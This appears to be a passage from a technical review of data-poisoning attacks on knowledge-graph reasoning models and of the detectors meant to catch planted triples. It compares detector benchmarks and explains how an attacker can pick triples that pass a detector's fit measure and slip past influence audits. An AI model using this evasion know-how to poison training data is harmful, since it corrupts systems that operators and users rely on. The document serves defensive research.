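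CAGED (2022) checks triples by measuring disagreement between two views of the graph. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Large Language Models with Reliable Knowledge Graphs* (2025), describes it in detail. Both views treat every triple as a node. In one, (BusyBox, targeted by, Conficker) is linked to other triples about BusyBox, and in the other, to triples about Conficker. A neural network computes a vector for the triple from its neighbours in each view, leaving out neighbours that receive very little attention. The facts about BusyBox concern routers and cameras, while those about Conficker concern Windows computers, so the two vectors should differ more than they would for a genuine triple. CAGED computes its final confidence in the triple from both the vectors' agreement and the TransE distance.

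A later version, AEKE, also compares the kinds of attributes that entities have. If one entity has a birth date and a gender while the other has a latitude and a population, "spouse of" is an unlikely relation between them. This comparison catches triples with mismatched entity types, but ROAR's false triples don't have mismatched types.

*Knowledge Graph Error Detection with Contrastive Confidence Adaption* (Liu, Liu and Hu, 2023) introduces CCA, a detector that uses text descriptions as evidence from outside the triples. CCA hides the tail of a triple and has the language model BERT predict it from the relation and the head's name and description, then hides the head and does the reverse. A second network makes the same predictions from a random sample of neighbouring triples. CCA treats a triple as suspicious if the predictions are poor or if the text-based and graph-based results disagree.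 A description of Conficker as a Windows worm should therefore be evidence against its supposed link to BusyBox.

### Accuracy by type of error

Liu and colleagues planted three types of error in separate tests. A random error replaces an entity or relation with any other. A semantically similar error replaces the tail with one that already occurs with the same relation and has a similar description. A real example is FB15k-237's listing of the actress Majel Barrett's profession as writer. A model-generated error is one of TransE's ten highest-ranked answers to a query about a triple withheld from its training. Liu and colleagues call the third type "adversarial", though they did not choose the errors to change a particular answer.

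In each test, 5% of the triples were errors. The table gives the percentage of errors among the 5% of triples that each detector rated most suspicious. This is also the percentage of all errors that the detector found, because the two groups are the same size. Choosing triples at random would score 5% on average.

| Detector | FB15k-237: random | Similar | Model-generated | WN18RR: random | Similar | Model-generated |
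|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 72.6 | 30.4 | 12.5 | 43.4 | 35.1 | 31.4 |
| Jia and colleagues | 73.0 | 31.8 | 12.8 | 44.8 | 39.1 | 35.9 |
| CAGED | 75.8 | 33.1 | 12.6 | 48.6 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| KG-BERT (text only) | 67.4 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 80.6 | 63.3 | 59.9 |
| CCA | 76.8 | 45.3 | 24.0 | 80.7 | 65.7 | 54.5 |

On FB15k-237, CCA detected 77% of the random errors but only 24% of the model-generated ones. TransE produced the model-generated errors because it scored them as plausible. This puts CAGED and Jia and colleagues' detector, which both use the TransE distance, at a disadvantage. Some of the "errors" may also be true facts missing from the graph, which a detector should accept.

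Text helped most on the sparser dataset, WN18RR, which has an average degree of 4.8, compared with 44.9 for FB15k-237. When Liu and colleagues mixed the three types of error and removed the text predictions, CCA's precision on WN18RR dropped from 73% to 42%. Graph evidence can also fail for entities with few triples in a dense graph. One error involved the actress Lauren Tom and the series *The Venture Bros.*, which have 15 and 17 triples. CCA ranked it among the most suspicious 2.2% of triples, while CAGED placed it at 35.1%. This weakness matters because entities with few triples are also the easiest to poison.

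Bougiatiotis and colleagues measured the AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a planted error as more suspicious than a genuine triple. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Each cell below shows the AUC with 10% added errors, then with 40%. The errors in FB15k use an entity that already occurs with the relation, while those in the other two graphs are random.

| Detector | WN18 | FB15k | Dementia graph |
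|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.65 | 0.57, 0.56 |
| CKRL | 0.89, 0.72 | 0.80, 0.77 | 0.55, 0.55 |
| PaTyBRED | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.91, 0.87 | 0.57, 0.56 |
| PRGE | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.57, 0.56 |

Every detector did little better than guessing on the dementia graph, which a program extracted from the abstracts of medical papers. PRGE's AUC was 0.57, lower than on WN18. Bougiatiotis and colleagues blame the dementia graph's sparsity and the errors it already contained, but the reversed copies in WN18 are a likelier cause of the gap, since they give many genuine triples a supporting link that a random error lacks. WN18 is nearly as sparse, with 3.5 triples per entity against the dementia graph's 2.8. Existing errors can't easily explain the gap either. If PRGE separated true from false triples as well as it does on WN18, but could not tell planted errors from existing ones,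 about 85% of the dementia graph would have to be wrong to lower its AUC to 0.57.

PRGE did better at the bottom of its ranking. Three experts read the 100 triples that it scored lowest in the original dementia graph, along with the source sentences, and judged only about 8% correct. However, the experts' error labels included "too general" and "too specific", which can apply to true but unhelpful statements, such as that cells are part of the medial geniculate body, a brain region. PRGE is evidently good at finding useless or badly extracted triples, but that is a different task from finding plausible false ones.

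The highest accuracy comes from the easiest test. Jia and colleagues report that their detector classified 97.7% of triples correctly on FB15k, compared with 86.8% for the TransE distance alone. Half the test triples were false, and the detector had trained on 483,142 false triples made by the same procedure. It also drew its path evidence from the whole graph, including the true test triples. Unless the researchers removed each triple before scoring it, the detector could count a true triple's own link as evidence for it, while most false triples had no such link. A planted triple is already in the graph and would have the same advantage. Liu and colleagues tested this detector on FB15k-237 with the false triples included in the graph, and it found 73% of the random errors and 32% of the similar ones.

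### When false triples are rare

ROAR's attacker planted 100 triples in a cyber-threat graph of 996,000 facts, or about one in 10,000. If the operator removed the most suspicious 10%, 99,600 facts would be lost, and 99.9% of them would not be planted triples even if the detector caught all 100. Many detector benchmarks use a planted-error rate of 5%. At that rate, the cyber-threat graph would contain 49,800 false triples, about 500 times as many as the attacker needed.

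When planted triples are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector misclassifies 2.3% of true triples and 2.3% of false ones, which matches the 97.7% accuracy that Jia and colleagues report. If true and false triples were equally common, 97.7% of the triples it flagged would be false. On the cyber-threat graph, it would flag about 98 planted triples and 22,900 others, so only 0.4% of the flagged triples would be planted. Reviewing them all would take about 450 hours at the 70 seconds per fact that Marchesin and colleagues assume for human checks. Deleting them all without review would remove about 230 other facts for every planted one.

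Zhang's results for CAGED on NELL-995 show the same effect on a smaller scale. Flagging the most suspicious 5% of triples gave a precision of 82% when planted errors made up 15% of the triples, 80% when they made up 10%, and 52% when they made up 5%. In the last case, CAGED also found 52% of the errors. If it put the same proportion of ROAR's 100 planted triples in its top 5%, the list would contain 52 planted triples and about 49,700 others, a precision of 0.1%.

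Some of the other facts on such a list are false, because real graphs contain ordinary errors, and removing those errors may improve the model. But Memariani and colleagues found that models trained on sparse graphs often depend on low-scoring triples, so deleting them automatically is risky.

Screening fewer triples reduces the problem. Suppose the operator already trusts an earlier snapshot, and the new one adds 10,000 triples, including the 100 planted ones. Run on only the added triples, the same hypothetical detector would flag 98 planted triples and about 228 others. Planted triples would make up 30% of those flagged, and a person could review them all in a little over six hours.

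### ROAR's defence tests

Xi and colleagues tested a filter that uses ROAR's measure of fit, the distance from the projected head to the tail, and removes the facts that fit worst. The table shows how this filtering affected Hits@5 on queries without the attacker's trigger.

| Facts removed | Vulnerability queries | Diagnosis queries | Freebase queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
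| Worst-fitting 10% | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Worst-fitting 30% | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

In the backdoor test on vulnerability queries, false triples alone had put the attacker's answer in the top five 55% of the time. When the filter removed 30% of facts instead of 10%, this success rate was 23 percentage points lower, but accuracy on ordinary vulnerability queries was also 21 points lower. The filter had less effect on the combined attack, in which misleading evidence in the query made up for the weaker poisoning.

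It is unclear how much of the protection came from removing planted triples. Deleting 30% of the facts at random would remove about 30 of the 100 planted triples. The deletions also make the victim's graph less like the surrogate graph the attacker used to plan the attack, which could weaken the attack even if most planted triples remained. Xi and colleagues measured the attacker's success rate, but separating these effects would require counting the planted triples removed and comparing the results with random deletion.

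Their other defence trains the model on adversarial queries. For each training query, the researchers add a copy that has misleading extra conditions but the same correct answer, so the model learns to discount those conditions. This training weakened the combined attack in the backdoor tests, especially when the training queries contained more misleading conditions than the attack used. It was much less effective against degrading attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong answer.

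Training on adversarial queries did not help against poisoning alone. In that attack, the damage comes from the graph, and the user's query contains no misleading condition for the model to ignore. If an operator takes the "correct" training answers from a poisoned graph, the training may even teach the model some of the attacker's answers.

### Detectors that learn from the poisoned graph

Most of these detectors learn what is normal from the same graph they check. In the toy space, suppose planted triples have moved BusyBox 1 unit to the right, so "targeted by" now leads to (5, 1). Conficker is 0.2 units from that point, and its probability rises from 0.69 to 0.96. Mirai is 1.5 units away, and its probability falls from 0.88 to 0.12. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would keep the false Conficker triple and delete the true Mirai triple.

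Detectors did better in tests with scattered errors. Bougiatiotis and colleagues trained their detectors on graphs in which the added errors were treated as true, and PRGE did as well on WN18 with 40% added errors as with 10%. But those errors followed no common pattern, whereas an attacker can add triples about a single entity that support one another.

The operator can avoid this circularity by training the detector on a snapshot that predates the attack. In the example, Mirai still scores 0.88 and Conficker 0.69 with the old vectors, so a cut-off between these values separates them. This detector has no vector for malware that first appears in the new snapshot, so the operator would need text or human review for those entities.

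### Triples chosen to fit

An attacker can also run a detector and keep only the triples that pass. ROAR comes close to this because its triples have plausible types and fit best by the filter's own measure. They should therefore resemble the similar and model-generated errors more than the random ones. On FB15k-237, CCA found only 45% of the similar errors and 24% of the model-generated ones. Neither group contains triples selected to change an answer, so we can't use these figures to predict how many of ROAR's triples CCA would catch.

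However, in the influence formula of Pezeshkpour and colleagues, a false triple to which the model already gives a high probability hardly moves the tail's vector. All else being equal, the attacker would need roughly 18 triples with a probability of 0.95 to match the effect of one with a probability of 0.12.

ROAR partly avoids this trade-off by measuring fit from the positions it is meant to move the vectors to. In the earlier example, Conficker was 0.2 units from the attacker's planned point but 0.8 units from the point in the clean embedding. A detector trained on the clean snapshot would measure the larger distance. Text descriptions provide another check, unless the attacker has planted false ones too.

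### Searching for errors through influence

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used CRIAGE to look for errors as well as to attack. They reasoned that a false triple is inconsistent with the facts around it, so removing it should hardly change the model's predictions of those facts. They chose 100 facts, added one false triple with the same tail as each, and retrained DistMult. For each fact, they then searched the triples that shared its tail and picked the one with the least influence on the model's prediction of that fact. The table gives the percentage of errors found.

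| Method | Random head and relation: first guess | Within two guesses | Random head only: first guess | Within two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.7 | 39.4 | 19.7 | 39.4 |
| Lowest model score | 16 | 37 | 26 | 47 |
| CRIAGE | 42 | 62 | 55 | 76 |

CRIAGE did much better than the model's own scores, which were little different from random guessing. But a random choice succeeded a fifth of the time, so the typical search had only about five candidates. The researchers also assumed that exactly one candidate was false. In a real graph, most facts have no planted error nearby, so the same search would flag a genuine triple almost every time.

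The reasoning also fails for deliberate attacks, because an attacker picks highly influential triples. An operator who deleted the least influential triples would leave the attacker's triples in place.

Influence is better used to audit individual answers that matter. The operator ranks training triples by how much they contributed to an answer and has someone check the top ones against their sources. If the model recommends a browser update for BusyBox, (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) should rank near the top. An audit avoids much of the problem of rarity because a person checks perhaps ten triples behind one answer instead of screening the whole graph.

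The single-link attacks on WN18RR partly support this, since several methods found the triples on which most of the targeted answers depended. CRIAGE is fast enough for larger graphs because it uses only the target's neighbourhood, whereas the exact influence functions that Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried ran out of memory with more than ten dimensions.

An audit that removes one triple at a time can miss planted triples that act together. For example, if 10 genuine triples imply position 0 for an entity and 15 planted ones imply position 1, the entity sits at the average, 0.6. Removing one planted triple moves it only to 0.583, so each looks nearly harmless, but removing all 15 moves it to 0. If the operator has recorded each triple's source, removing all triples from one source and retraining would reveal their combined effect.

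Indirect edits are harder to find in an audit than with a detector that scores the whole graph, because the detector checks every triple regardless of its distance from the question. CRIAGE considers only triples that share the target's tail, so it would miss an edit one hop further away. Such edits had small effects in the experiments, which suggests starting an audit with the triples around each entity on the path. This is practical with CQD because it identifies the intermediate entity in a multi-hop query, so an analyst can audit the links to and from Mirai separately. Query2Box does not identify an intermediate entity, and a false edge may have changed its operators through training queries about other entities.

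### Trusted data and certified defences

Researchers have used trusted data to detect errors in knowledge graphs. According to Liu and colleagues, CrossVal compares a graph with a human-curated repository, and KAEL uses active learning, in which a program selects triples for people to label. They describe the active-learning results as promising, though the KAEL study used random errors. Trusted data also covers only what its curators know, so it might contradict a false statement about a capital city but contain nothing on how to mitigate new malware.

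A language model has wider coverage, but it can reject many true facts if the operator only asks it to judge triples. Four models estimated the accuracy of Marchesin and colleagues' DBpedia sample at 47% to 72%, while human judges found it to be 85%. A model that accepts at most 72% of the triples must reject at least 15% of the true ones. At that rate, it would flag about 150,000 true facts in a graph the size of the cyber-threat one.

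None of the detectors described here is a certified defence, which would guarantee that no set of up to k changed triples can alter a particular answer. One general way to get this guarantee is to divide the triples into separate groups by a fixed rule, train a model on each group, and return the models' most common answer. Adding or deleting one triple affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading answer is more than 2k votes ahead of every other, k such changes can't displace it.

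A guarantee against 100 planted triples requires a lead of more than 200 votes, and so at least 201 models. On the cyber-threat graph, each model would learn from about 5,000 facts, too few to mention even 6% of the entities. Both links of a two-hop path would be in the same model's training data only once in 201 cases. A guarantee against two planted triples needs only five models, each with about 199,000 facts, but ROAR's default budget is 100 triples.
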